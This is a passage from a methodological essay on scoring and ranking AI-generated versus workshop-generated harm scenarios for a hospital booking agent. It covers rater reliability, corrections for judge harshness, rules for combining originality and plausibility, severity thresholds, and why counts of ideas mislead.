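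The experts' averages were therefore about equally precise for both qualities, with a typical error of roughly half a point. The ideas were also much alike, since 20 of the 22 proposed some form of machine learning for solving equations. But *S* captures only the differences that judges agree on, so it would also be small if the ideas differed in feasibility and the experts could not see how. Only ideas of known feasibility could distinguish these explanations, and the planted impossible scenarios can provide them for the hospital. If judges reliably give those scenarios a 1, they can recognise an implausible scenario.

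A low reliability figure limits what the scores can be used for, whatever its cause. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three of these experts would be enough to reach a reliability of about .70 for originality, but feasibility would require about 17. Organisers who expect most scenarios to be plausible should report the typical gap between judges in points alongside reliability. They should not add absurd scenarios to the calculation to raise the figure, because reliability across a mixture of sensible and absurd scenarios is weak evidence of how well judges can rank the sensible ones.

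The mathematicians' scores also show how inconsistent a single judge can be. Two of the 22 ideas came from the same model and were worded almost identically. One expert gave them 3 and 7 for originality, and another gave them 1 and 7 for clarity. The hospital could measure each judge's consistency by repeating two or three scenarios, lightly reworded, late in the judge's list. If judges' first and second scores often differ by two points, adding more judges will help, but choosing judges with similar backgrounds probably won't.

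### Harsh judges and partial sets

The six mathematicians' average scores for originality ranged from 3.9 to 6.2. These differences in harshness did not distort the ranking of the ideas, because all six rated every idea. Ruan and colleagues describe their reliability figures as absolute agreement, but only the formula for consistency reproduces them from the published scores. The formula for agreement gives 0.77 instead of 0.823 for originality, and 0.40 instead of 0.453 for feasibility.

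Differences in harshness would matter if each expert had rated only some of the scenarios. Organisers often want this, since busy people are more likely to agree to read 16 scenarios than 39. But a scenario rated by two harsh judges will look worse than an equally good one rated by two generous judges. Measuring consistency no longer removes the problem, because the judges' harshness varies from scenario to scenario. The usual calculation from averages also becomes harder when ratings are missing, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark note in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*.

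The judges' sets therefore need to overlap. With five judges there are ten possible pairs, and the hospital can give each pair about four of its 39 scenarios. Each judge then reads about 16 and shares some with every other judge. Without overlap, nobody could tell a harsh judge from one who had received weak scenarios. Each judge should also get the same proportion of scenarios from each method, so that harshness affects both methods equally. However, only two judges rate each scenario, so if a single judge's reliability is 0.30, their combined reliability is just 0.46.

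A statistical model can then estimate each judge's harshness and correct for it. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, treats a score as the result of a contest between the scenario and the judge. For the choice between a 3 and a 4, with all three quantities on a common scale, it assumes that

ln(probability of a 4 / probability of a 3) = originality − harshness − threshold

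where the threshold is how hard it is in general to earn a 4 rather than a 3. Suppose a scenario's originality is 0.5 above the threshold. A generous judge with a harshness of −0.5 will choose the 4 over the 3 about 73% of the time, and a harsh judge at +0.5 will do so 50% of the time. The computer finds the values that best fit all the scores, then calculates what an average judge would have given each scenario.

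Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, tested how much this helps. They used data from 298 people who completed six creative tasks, such as finding unusual uses for objects, with four judges rating every response. With all the ratings, the correction made almost no difference. They then removed half the ratings, leaving two of the four judges for each person. The uncorrected scores correlated at .79 with the corrected scores from the full data, and the correction raised this to .95. With a quarter of the ratings, it raised the correlation from .64 to .74.

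Correcting for harshness will probably help less with harm scenarios. Each person in that study had an average of 296 ratings in the full data, while a scenario might have two. In a second data set, 132 people wrote two metaphors each. When Primi and colleagues kept 43% of the ratings from this set, the corrected and uncorrected scores both correlated at .74 with the benchmark. The correction cannot replace the information lost when fewer people read each scenario.

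Judge response theory, which Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed in 2019, treats judges like exam questions, some of which are harder than others and some better at telling strong students from weak ones. Its models can therefore estimate how sharply each judge distinguishes between scenarios, as well as how harsh the judge is. This would give less weight to a judge who awards 3s and 4s almost at random. But estimating two or more quantities per judge takes a lot of data, and a few dozen scenarios may not be enough. The models also estimate how discerning a judge is from how well their scores fit the rest of the panel's, so they may give the least weight to the one person who knows something the others don't.

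### Agreement without accuracy

A mistake that all the judges share, such as the false belief that a clerk has to confirm every mass cancellation, can even raise the intraclass correlation. If they all mark down the scenarios with mass cancellations, the gap between those scenarios and the rest counts as part of *S*. A shared preference for long or well-written scenarios has the same effect.

In Si and colleagues' first study of AI-generated research ideas, experts rated ideas on paper and preferred the language model's, but they did not agree closely about individual ideas. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's ratings to pick out the top and bottom quarters. The other half agreed only 56.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. Agreement on finished papers at two AI conferences was 66.0% and 71.9%.

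For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea within a preferred topic, 19 from human experts and 24 from the model, without revealing who had written it. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the data set but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The average scores out of 10 changed as follows:

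| Quality | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' ideas had been behind but finished slightly ahead, although with so few projects those final differences could be due to chance.

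Random disagreement can't easily explain this, since it should affect both groups' scores in the same way. The first reviewers seem to have shared a bias towards the model's ideas, even though they disagreed about individual ideas. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would have measured that bias more precisely without removing it.

The reviewers' comments suggest where it came from. Reviewers who had only a proposal often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method beat simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned. One of the model's ideas relied partly on a data set that did not exist. Six others proposed studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with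 cheaper automatic checks. Leaving those six out did not change the result.

The two sets of scores also measured partly different things. "Effectiveness" in the first set was a prediction of how well an idea would work, while in the second it was based on the results of carrying the idea out. The researchers who carried out the experts' ideas spent about 19 hours longer on average, which may have helped those projects. However, reviewers rated code quality and faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups.

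An idea's score on paper correlated only weakly with its later score. For the model's ideas, the correlations ranged from −0.32 for excitement to 0.17 for effectiveness, and for the experts' ideas from −0.08 for novelty to 0.21 for excitement. Unreliable scores lower correlations. The highest expected correlation between two sets of scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so if both sets had a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect underlying relationship would appear as a correlation of only 0.4. The low correlations therefore don't prove that expert judgment of ideas is worthless, but they give no reason to rely on it.

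Judges of harm scenarios may accept that an agent can open a certain record because they read it in the scenario, just as reviewers accepted that a proposed method would work. Nobody should carry out a harm scenario, but the hospital could run a smaller version of the follow-up. It could choose ten scenarios at random, five from each method, and have a technician work through them on a test copy of the booking system. New judges would then rate their plausibility after reading the technician's notes. If one method's scores fell much further than the other's, the original comparison would be in doubt, even if the first panel had agreed closely.

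### When to keep the disagreement

Sometimes the judge who disagrees is the only one who is right. In one scenario, the agent fills a cancelled slot by moving a chemotherapy session forward two days, and the patient receives treatment she is too ill to have. Four judges give this a 2 for plausibility because they can't see how an earlier appointment would lead to the harm. The fifth, a cancer nurse, gives it a 5 because she knows that the blood test to check whether the patient is fit for treatment is booked for the day before the original session. The patient would now arrive without a new result, and a hurried team might rely on last month's.

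The average is 2.6 and the median is 2, so the scenario would probably drop off the hospital's list. If the organisers removed the nurse's score as an outlier, the agreement figure would improve, but they would lose the panel's most useful information.

Many-facet Rasch programs can help find such cases. They calculate how far each judge's scores depart from what the model predicts, and Primi and colleagues treat values above 1.4 as a sign of many unexpected scores. A careless judge and a well-informed one can both exceed 1.4, so the organisers should ask for the judge's reasons before deciding anything. If the nurse's account of the blood test is correct, the hospital should act on the scenario whatever its average score.

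Judges from different professions can also disagree as groups. Suppose the clerks' plausibility scores correlate at 0.7 with one another, as do the engineers', but the two groups' scores are unrelated. The average would then represent neither group. The organisers should report each group's scores separately and find out what each group knows that the other does not.

Other disagreements come from mistakes, and a judge who misread the scale or ignored the attached list can score the scenarios again. When nobody can explain a difference, averaging is still the best treatment. In either case, publishing every judge's scores, as Ruan and colleagues did, lets readers see whether an average of 3 came from five judges who all gave a 3 or from a panel split between 1 and 5.

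## Combining originality and plausibility into one score

Each of the hospital's scenarios now has an average score for originality and another for plausibility. The managers don't have time to investigate every scenario, so they want to know which to start with. Merging the two scores gives them a single ranking, but the order depends on how the scores are merged.

### Four rules

The four scenarios here are each followed by an originality score and then a plausibility score. In the first, the agent persuades surgeons to operate on healthy people (5, 1). In the second, it sends one patient's details to another (1, 5). In the third, it misreads a date format and cancels a month of kidney clinics (3, 3). In the fourth, a stranger who now has a patient's old phone number cancels that patient's appointment, although the agent normally asks for a date of birth first (2, 2).

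| Scenario | Scores | Average | Product | At least 3 on both | Unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless operations | 5, 1 | 3 | 5 | Fails | Kept |
| Details sent to the wrong patient | 1, 5 | 3 | 5 | Fails | Kept |
| Cancelled kidney clinics | 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | Passes | Kept |
| Stranger with an old number | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | Fails | Dropped |

In an average, a point gained on one rating fully makes up for a point lost on the other, so the first three scenarios tie. That trade-off is hard to defend here, because a scenario that can't happen is no use to the hospital, however original it is.

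Multiplying the originality and plausibility ratings lets a high rating on one only partly make up for a low rating on the other. If two scenarios have the same sum, the one with more balanced ratings gets the higher product, which is why the kidney clinics rank first. But the needless operations still score 5, above the stranger with the old number at 4, although the judges consider the operations impossible.

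Under a minimum standard, a high rating on one scale can't make up for a rating below the bar on the other. But a tiny difference can decide whether a scenario passes. With a bar of 3, a scenario at (5, 2.9) fails and one at (3, 3) passes, even though a panel's average can easily be wrong by half a point. The rule also doesn't rank the scenarios that pass, so the managers need a second rule for that, such as ranking by originality alone.

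The fourth option is to keep the two ratings separate and drop a scenario only if another one scores higher on both. The managers then don't have to decide how much plausibility a point of originality is worth. However, this often leaves a long list, because judges tend to rate more original ideas as less feasible, so many scenarios will score higher than others on one rating and lower on the other. An impossible scenario will also always stay on the list if it has the highest originality score in the pool.

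The differences between the rules shrink when only very high scores count. On a five-point scale, a scenario that averages at least 4 must have at least 3 on both ratings. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) ranks scientific papers from 1 to 100 for novelty and for citations, averages the two ranks, and calls the top 10% highly creative. If the two ranks were unrelated, the cut-off would be an average of about 78, so even the most novel paper would need more citations than about 55% of the others.

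### What the weights do

Organisers who care more about one quality can give it more weight in the average. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored teams' proposals for combining two objects without knowing which team had written them. Originality made up 70% of the creativity score, appropriateness 15% and level of detail 15%. Appropriateness covered usefulness, feasibility and whether anybody would need the product. With these weights, a gain of less than 1.5 points in originality would offset a drop from the top to the bottom of the seven-point appropriateness scale. That may suit a study of inventive teams, but a hospital that used the same weights to rank harm scenarios could end up with many that can't happen.

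People often choose weights by asking how important each quality is. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that rank countries, explains that the weights in an average are rates of exchange between qualities. The hospital's managers should therefore ask how many points of plausibility they would give up for one more point of originality. If they would reject any scenario below a certain level of plausibility, however original the scenario, they need a minimum plausibility score.

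The spread of the scores also affects how much each rating counts. The six mathematicians' average scores for research ideas varied much more in originality than in feasibility, so an average with equal weights would have ranked those ideas mostly by originality. The organisers can give both ratings similar influence by standardising the scores on each scale, which means subtracting that scale's average from each score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. But if the judges' plausibility scores hardly differ, standardising magnifies small differences that may be due to chance.

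Replacing scores with ranks, as the study of scientific papers did, creates another problem, because a scenario's rank depends on which other scenarios are in the pool. In an example from the OECD handbook, four countries earn points for their ranks on seven indicators. Country A comes first with 13 points and country C third with 11. If the analyst removes country D, which came last, and recounts the points, C comes first and A last. Similarly, a hospital that ranked its scenarios could change which one comes first by deleting a low-ranked one.

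### Multiplication and where the scale starts

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist, makes the main case for multiplying in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*. If creativity is originality times adaptiveness, an idea that completely lacks either one scores zero. This rightly rules out both a reinvented wheel, which works but isn't new, and a cinder-block aeroplane, which is new but can't fly. Adding the two qualities would instead give each invention half the maximum score, as much as an idea that is fairly new and works fairly well. Simonton overstates the problem when he argues that adding would make both inventions extremely creative.

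This argument about how to define creativity only works if the scale has a true zero, as Simonton requires. On such a scale, like height or weight, zero means the quality is absent and 4 is twice as much as 2. *CreativeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems' creativity, comes closer to this than most rating studies. It multiplies a solution's quality, from 0 to 1, by its novelty, from 0 to 3, so that a wrong answer gets little credit for being unusual. In a sample, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.78 with experts' rankings. This supports the measure as a whole, but averaging quality and novelty might have worked as well.

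When the two scores are multiplied, the winner can depend on whether the scale starts at 1 or 0. Suppose one scenario scores (4.9, 2) and another (3, 3) on a scale from 1 to 5. The first wins by 9.8 to 9. If the organisers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the scores would be (3.9, 1) and (2, 2), and the first would lose by 3.9 to 4.

The algebra shows why. With *o* for originality and *p* for plausibility on the 1 to 5 scale, the product on the 0 to 4 scale is

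(*o* − 1)(*p* − 1) = *op* − (*o* + *p*) + 1

so renumbering takes the sum of the two scores away from their product. The first scenario's product was 0.8 higher, but its sum is 0.9 higher, so it loses its lead. Starting the scale at a higher number has the opposite effect. If the answers ran from 11 to 15, the needless operations would get 15 × 11 = 165 and the kidney clinics 13 × 13 = 169, which is almost a tie, as with an average. Averages don't have this problem, because renumbering changes every scenario's average by the same amount.

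Psychologists often multiply two measured qualities, such as ability and motivation, to predict a third. In *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules*, Busemeyer and Jones (1983) explain that the arbitrary starting points of the scales distort the results. They also warn that multiplying magnifies measurement error. The most original scenarios have the least certain products, because a half-point error in plausibility changes the product by 2.5 when originality is 5, but by only 0.5 when originality is 1.

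If the organisers still want to multiply the two ratings, a 0 to 4 scale makes more sense, provided that 0 means "already on the list" for originality and "cannot happen" for plausibility. An impossible scenario then scores zero, as Simonton intended. However, the step from 0 to 1 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

Researchers also have to decide whether to average the judges' scores before or after multiplying. If one judge rates a scenario 5 for originality and 1 for plausibility, and another gives the reverse, averaging first produces 3 on each scale and a product of 9. Multiplying first produces 5 for each judge, so the average is 5. If separate panels rate originality and plausibility, only averaging first is possible.

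### Letting the judges do the merging

The organisers could avoid formulas by asking for one overall score. Horizon scans, in which experts look for emerging issues that few people have noticed, often work this way. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), 27 participants gave each of 70 possible threats and opportunities a single score from 1 to 1,000, meant to reflect its plausibility, novelty and impact on society. Because some people use more of the scale than others, the researchers standardised each participant's scores before averaging them.

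Instructions can limit how judges trade one quality against another. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, the lowest score was for well-known issues and for little-known issues unlikely to have much effect on the environment, so one failing was enough to give an issue the lowest score. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, kept the single score but also asked participants whether they had heard of each issue, which gave them a separate check on novelty.

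Without such instructions, judges seem to give novelty much more weight. Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues (2015), in *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, collected answers to a verbal task and a drawing task from 1,500 people. A total of 18 judges rated the answers for novelty, usefulness or creativity, and the researchers calculated how well the first two ratings predicted the third. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, give the figures as .75 to .81 for novelty and .26 to .32 for usefulness. (A figure of .75 means that when novelty rises by one standard deviation, creativity rises by three-quarters of one.)

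Diedrich and colleagues found that usefulness predicted creativity only among highly novel ideas. If people simply averaged novelty and usefulness, the same increase in usefulness would raise creativity equally for every idea. The result looks more like people multiply the two, and even more like they decide in two stages, first judging whether an idea is new and then, if it is, whether it would work. It doesn't prove either rule, because Busemeyer and Jones show that unevenly spaced scales can make an additive relationship look multiplicative.

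People give usefulness more weight when an idea could affect the real world. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues asked members of the public to rate 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe, and 10 real proposals for reviving declining cities. For the unusual uses, the average weights were 0.48 for novelty and 0.08 for usefulness; for the city proposals, they were 0.38 and 0.24. Harm scenarios are more like the city proposals, so judges asked for an overall score might give plausibility more weight than Diedrich's judges gave usefulness. However, the weights varied a lot between participants. Some of that variation must be noise, because each person rated only ten proposals.

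Preparing the judges differently can also change what an overall score reflects. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, had 72 people with science or engineering degrees rate the originality of solutions to design problems. About half first saw three example solutions with scores of 1, 3 and 5. This group's originality scores depended less on how far a solution was from everyday ideas, but agreed with earlier experts' scores about as well as the other group's did.

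These studies show how people use the words "creative" and "original", not how the hospital should weigh originality and plausibility. A person can sensibly call a scenario creative without wanting to spend money on it. But the studies do add to the case for separate ratings, which the organisers can combine with a published formula.

### Whether severity belongs in the score

Severity could be a third part of the formula. The two bioengineering scans counted impact as well as novelty, while Zhou and colleagues' combined score for AI risks left novelty out. Severity matters when the hospital decides what to fix first, but it does not help to compare how inventive two methods are. If the organisers included severity, they could raise the model's scores by adding "end every scenario with a death" to its prompt, without finding any new harms.

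Multiplying by severity can also rank the worst harms too low. Engineers have long used a similar method for possible faults in a product, rating each fault from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplying the three ratings. A potentially fatal fault rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, which ranks it below a nuisance rated 4, 4 and 3, which scores 48. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number Scores?*, the American and German car industry groups dropped the multiplied score from their joint handbook in 2019. Engineers now look up the three ratings in a table that gives each fault a priority.

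The hospital could similarly keep severity out of the score and use it to set how plausible a scenario has to be. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent cancel every appointment in the region overnight and delete the waiting lists. The judges give this a 2 for plausibility because staff should be able to restore the lists from nightly backups. If the minimum were 3, nobody would look into it.

The case for a lower bar is that when a harm would be very costly, even a small chance of preventing it can justify an investigation. If it costs £2,000 to investigate a scenario, and the harm would cost £10 million, the investigation is worth the money if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the harm. For a harm costing £20,000, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 10. Another reason to set a lower bar for catastrophes is that a hospital may not recover from one, whereas it can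 learn from a small mistake.

If the plausibility threshold is low enough, any frightening story will pass. A writer can make a harm as large as they like by changing "the region" to "the country", and no judge can tell a chance of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 5 million. If a harm's size can always make up for doubts about its plausibility, managers will spend their time on the scenarios with the most deaths, whether or not anybody can explain how they would happen. Many of these scenarios would also compete for money, since the hospital can't investigate 50 catastrophes at £2,000 each as easily as one.

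Both arguments have merit, so the minimum plausibility score should drop for catastrophic harms, but no lower than 2. A judge who gives a 2 has to name the safeguard that would normally stop the harm, and the hospital can test it. In this case, a technician tries to restore the waiting lists from last night's backup. If that works, the hospital can set the scenario aside. If it fails, the hospital has found a serious weakness with an afternoon's work. A scenario that scores 1 is impossible and remains excluded, however many people die in it, unless someone shows that the judges had a fact wrong.

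A rescue rule can let judges keep scenarios that an average score would wrongly exclude. Wintle and colleagues let participants rescue issues that were about to drop off the list, and the participants rescued two. At the hospital, the cancer nurse could use such a rule to keep the chemotherapy scenario that the other four judges scored low. Each judge might get one rescue and have to give a reason for using it. The organisers should apply the rule before anyone knows which method produced which scenario, and report the results both with and without the rescued scenarios.

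### Choosing the rule before unblinding

Organisers can choose among four rules and any number of weights, so if they already know which method produced each scenario, they can usually find a formula that favours the method they prefer. They should write down the rule before they match the scores to the methods, and preferably before the judges start. The record should include the weights, the thresholds, the numbering of the scale and the order of averaging.

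For a hospital that wants to extend its risk register, the best rule is probably to drop scenarios rated below 3 for plausibility, or below 2 if the harm would be catastrophic, and rank the rest by originality. This excludes harms that can't happen, and small differences in plausibility don't affect the ranking. The cutoff of 3 is partly arbitrary, so the organisers should repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 2.5 and 3.5.

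They should also check whether the same method wins with other weights. Suppose the workshop's scenarios average 2.8 for originality and 4.2 for plausibility, and the model's average 3.6 and 3.2. With equal weights, the workshop wins by 3.5 to 3.4. If originality counts for 70%, the model wins by 3.48 to 3.22. The lead changes hands when originality counts for about 56%, and the organisers can report that figure so that readers can apply their own priorities. (These are averages per scenario, and how many good scenarios each method found is a separate matter.)

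Some results stay the same under almost any choice of weights. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on technological achievement using five weighting methods. Finland ranks first under all five, once in a tie, while South Korea ranks anywhere from second to sixth. If the hospital's result is as stable as Finland's, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the organisers can name a winner. If the result changes with the weights, as South Korea's does, they should report only that the workshop's scenarios were more plausible and the model's more original.

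## Why idea counts mislead and what to count instead

An average score per scenario does not show how many good scenarios a method found. A workshop that writes down only one excellent scenario will have a higher average than one that writes down the same scenario and ten decent ones. So the managers also need a score for each method's whole list. The obvious one is the number of entries, 40 for the model and 12 for the workshop. Reinig and Briggs (2008) write in *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation* that most researchers who study idea generation have relied mainly on such counts.

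### How a list grows without getting better

A model can raise its idea count by repeating one harm for different patients. If it writes that the agent books a kidney patient into a clinic that has closed, then writes the same about heart patients, skin patients and children, the list grows by three entries but the hospital learns nothing more. Restating an entry has the same effect. For example, "Patients without smartphones lose out" may reappear ten lines later as "the agent deepens digital exclusion". The count also includes impossible entries, such as one in which the agent persuades surgeons to operate on healthy people.

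Splitting one idea into several is harder to spot. One nurse might write a single entry in which the agent misreads a date, cancels a month of clinics and leaves patients without treatment. Another might list those three events separately and get three entries from the same idea. *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* points out that researchers who compare design methods have no clear way to decide when two ideas differ enough to count separately. Reinig and Briggs counted "Hire more faculty and build more computer labs" as two ideas. The hospital's editor similarly turned the workshop's 12 entries into 15 scenarios by splitting notes that contained more than one harm. A comparison is fair if the organisers apply one rule to both methods, but the totals mean little to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

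### The same fault in creativity tests

Psychologists have the same problem with tests that ask people to list unusual uses for a brick or a paper clip. Scorers traditionally gave each answer points for originality and added them up. A person who gives 12 answers worth one point each therefore outscores a person who gives three answers worth three points each, by 12 to 9. Total originality tracks the number of answers, which psychologists call fluency, so closely that the two scores measure much the same thing. In 2008 the psychologist Paul Silvia and his colleagues showed this confounding again and tested other ways of scoring.

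The simplest remedy is to divide the total by the number of answers, but this penalizes people for adding an answer that scores below their average. If a person's only answer is worth three points and she adds one worth two, her score falls to 2.5. Averaging therefore rewards people for withholding weaker answers, which is counterproductive in a workshop that is looking for harms.

Silvia and his colleagues favoured another remedy, which is to score only a few answers. Each person picks their own two most creative answers, and judges rate those. Writing more answers then brings no automatic gain, but the score depends partly on how well people recognise their best ideas. Researchers can avoid this by having judges rate every answer and taking the two highest scores from each list. That gives longer lists an advantage again, because they have more chances to include something exceptional.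 This advantage distorts a test of a person's creativity, but it is less of a problem for the hospital, which wants exceptional scenarios and doesn't mind if a method finds them by trying more often.

### The case for producing more

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who introduced brainstorming, thought it "almost axiomatic that quantity breeds quality". He expected the second half of a session to yield more good ideas than the first. Briggs, Reinig and colleagues (1997), in *Quality as a Function of Quantity in Electronic Brainstorming*, suggest how a bad idea could lead to a good one. In their example, an impractical proposal in 1909 to send letters across the sea by balloon could have prompted someone else to think of aeroplanes.

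The experiment that did most to justify counting ideas appears in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987). The researchers gave 48 German schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Half of the boys talked in groups of four. The others worked alone, and the researchers pooled the ideas of four boys at a time. Within each half, some boys expected to be assessed individually and others jointly. An assistant who did not know which kind of group had produced each set of ideas removed the duplicates. An idea counted as good if it received the best mark for either originality or feasibility and at least the second-best mark for the other.

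| How the boys worked | Assessment they expected | Ideas per four boys | Good ideas | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Individual | 32.3 | 3.0 | 9% |
| Together | Joint | 23.7 | 2.0 | 8% |
| Alone | Individual | 84.3 | 13.3 | 16% |
| Alone | Joint | 64.7 | 5.7 | 9% |

Diehl and Stroebe found that the number of ideas correlated at .82 with the number of good ones, so they decided that rating quality was not worth the effort and only counted ideas in their later experiments. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a higher correlation of .893 between quantity and quality, from 69 groups of three to eight people. Its measure of quality combined originality with usefulness.

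Such correlations are partly arithmetic. If one idea in ten is good, whoever produces them, a group with 80 ideas will have about eight good ones and a group with 30 about three. Producing more is then an advantage, and a count is a quick substitute for ratings. But this works only if the share of good ideas stays the same. In Diehl and Stroebe's experiment, boys who worked alone and expected individual assessment had 30% more ideas than those who expected joint assessment, but more than twice as many good ones. With three sets of boys in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. It still shows how poorly a count can track the number of good ideas, even among pupils of similar age working on the same question. The share of good ideas could differ much more between hospital clerks and a language model.

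### When more ideas bring few good ones

Later experiments found a weaker link between the number of ideas and the number of good ones. Briggs and colleagues had 58 groups of five students type solutions to 19 connected problems at an imaginary business school, such as overcrowded classes and a falling reputation. Groups produced 51 ideas on average in 40 minutes. The number of ideas correlated .93 with the number of useless ideas, .42 with the number of good ones and .25 with the number of outstanding ones, which solved the school's main problems completely. A group needed about 25 more ideas to get one more good one.

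Briggs and colleagues warn that the task may explain part of this result. Only a few solutions could fix the school's main problems, and most groups found most of them. Groups with few ideas therefore came up with about as many outstanding solutions as groups with many.

Reinig and Briggs later gave a version of the same task to 14 groups and recorded when each idea appeared. The groups averaged 38 ideas, of which 2.5 received the top rating. The group with the fewest ideas (18) had the most top-rated ones (five), while a group with 62 ideas had two. The correlation between a group's total and its number of top-rated ideas, calculated from the published figures, is 0.08. It would be 0.50 without the 18-idea group, so 14 groups are too few to settle how strong the link is.

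The clearer result is that good ideas became rarer as the sessions went on, the opposite of what Osborn expected. Reinig and Briggs suggest two reasons: a problem may have only so many good solutions, and people get stuck on one line of thought and produce variations on it. They also point out that many earlier experiments lasted 15 minutes or less, perhaps too short for the decline to show. *Bounded Ideation Theory* (Briggs and Reinig, 2010) adds limits on people's attention, knowledge and commitment to the group's goal as further possible reasons.

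These experiments studied people. A language model does not get tired after 40 minutes, but it can keep returning to the same theme. In Si and colleagues' first study, about 95% of the model's research ideas were duplicates. The hospital could check for diminishing returns by keeping the model's entries in their original order and comparing the number of good entries in the first 20 and the last 20.

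### Four measures and different winners

Reinig, Briggs and Nunamaker (2007), in *On the Measurement of Ideation Quality*, examine the four usual ways to score a whole list. Researchers can count the ideas, add up their quality scores, average those scores, or count the ideas that reach a chosen standard. The example below applies all four to three short lists, with an overall quality score from 1 to 5 for each scenario and a standard of 4:

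| List | Scores | Number | Sum | Average | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 1 |

List B has the most scenarios and the highest total score, but none of its scenarios are good. List C has the highest average score because its author stopped after one scenario. List A has the most scenarios that the hospital would want to act on.

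Reinig and colleagues found similar reversals in real data. They ran an experiment with three levels of social comparison, in which people compare their output with that of others, and the conclusion depended on which measure they used. They recommend counting only good ideas and question earlier research that relied on the other three measures. This criticism applies to the six studies in Diehl and Stroebe's review that added up quality scores, all of which found that people working alone beat groups that talked. Studies that used averages, counts of good ideas or counts of original ideas showed no consistent pattern.

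Adding up scores also assumes that several weak ideas can be worth as much as one strong idea. Briggs and colleagues ask whether four bad ideas offer the same value as one good one. Counting only the ideas above a set standard avoids this problem, because judges only have to decide whether each idea is above it.

However, a scenario that barely meets the standard counts as much as an excellent one. If the hospital can investigate only two or three scenarios, it may care more about the best ones on each list than about how many pass.

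### Judging a method by its best ideas

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that most organisations looking for new products would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 good ones. A firm that needs one new product can discard the rest of its ideas, so the researchers judged each method by the quality of its best ideas.

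Forty-four design students, in groups of four, invented products for student athletes or student rooms. Each student used both a team method, in which the group worked together for 30 minutes, and a hybrid method, in which they worked alone for 10 minutes and together for 20. A panel of 41 business students then rated the commercial value of the 443 ideas from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings per idea.

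| Measure | Hybrid method | Team method |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.45 | 11.82 |
| Average value of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average value of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

The hybrid method led by 0.27 points on average quality but by 0.85 points on the five best ideas, so comparing only the averages would miss most of its advantage. A separate survey of 88 potential customers gave similar results on both measures.

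The last row shows that producing a long list of ideas does not ensure that the best ones are chosen. The five ideas that hybrid groups chose were no better than their typical ones, so most of their excellent ideas were left out. The teams chose ideas slightly better than their average, but well below their five best. For both kinds of group, the correlation between their ranking of their own ideas and the judges' ranking was at most 0.2. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, likewise report earlier findings that groups with more ideas have more good ones but do not select better ones. The hospital should therefore have judges who had no part in writing the scenarios pick the finalists, rather than asking the workshop or the model to pick its own.

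### The best of 12 and the best of 40

Girotra and colleagues treat each idea as a random draw from a range of possible qualities. If *F*(*z*) is the chance that one idea falls at or below a level *z*, the chance that all *n* ideas do so is

*F*(*z*)^*n*

This shrinks as *n* grows, so the expected quality of the best idea rises with the length of the list.

Suppose the scenarios' quality follows a bell curve and each one is independent of the others. About 2.28% of scenarios will then be more than two standard deviations above the average. The chance that a list contains at least one of them is

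12 scenarios: 1 − 0.9772^12 ≈ 0.24

40 scenarios: 1 − 0.9772^40 ≈ 0.60

The same assumptions give the average quality of the best scenario on lists of different lengths:

| Scenarios on the list | Best scenario, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 22 | 1.91 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 80 | 2.43 |

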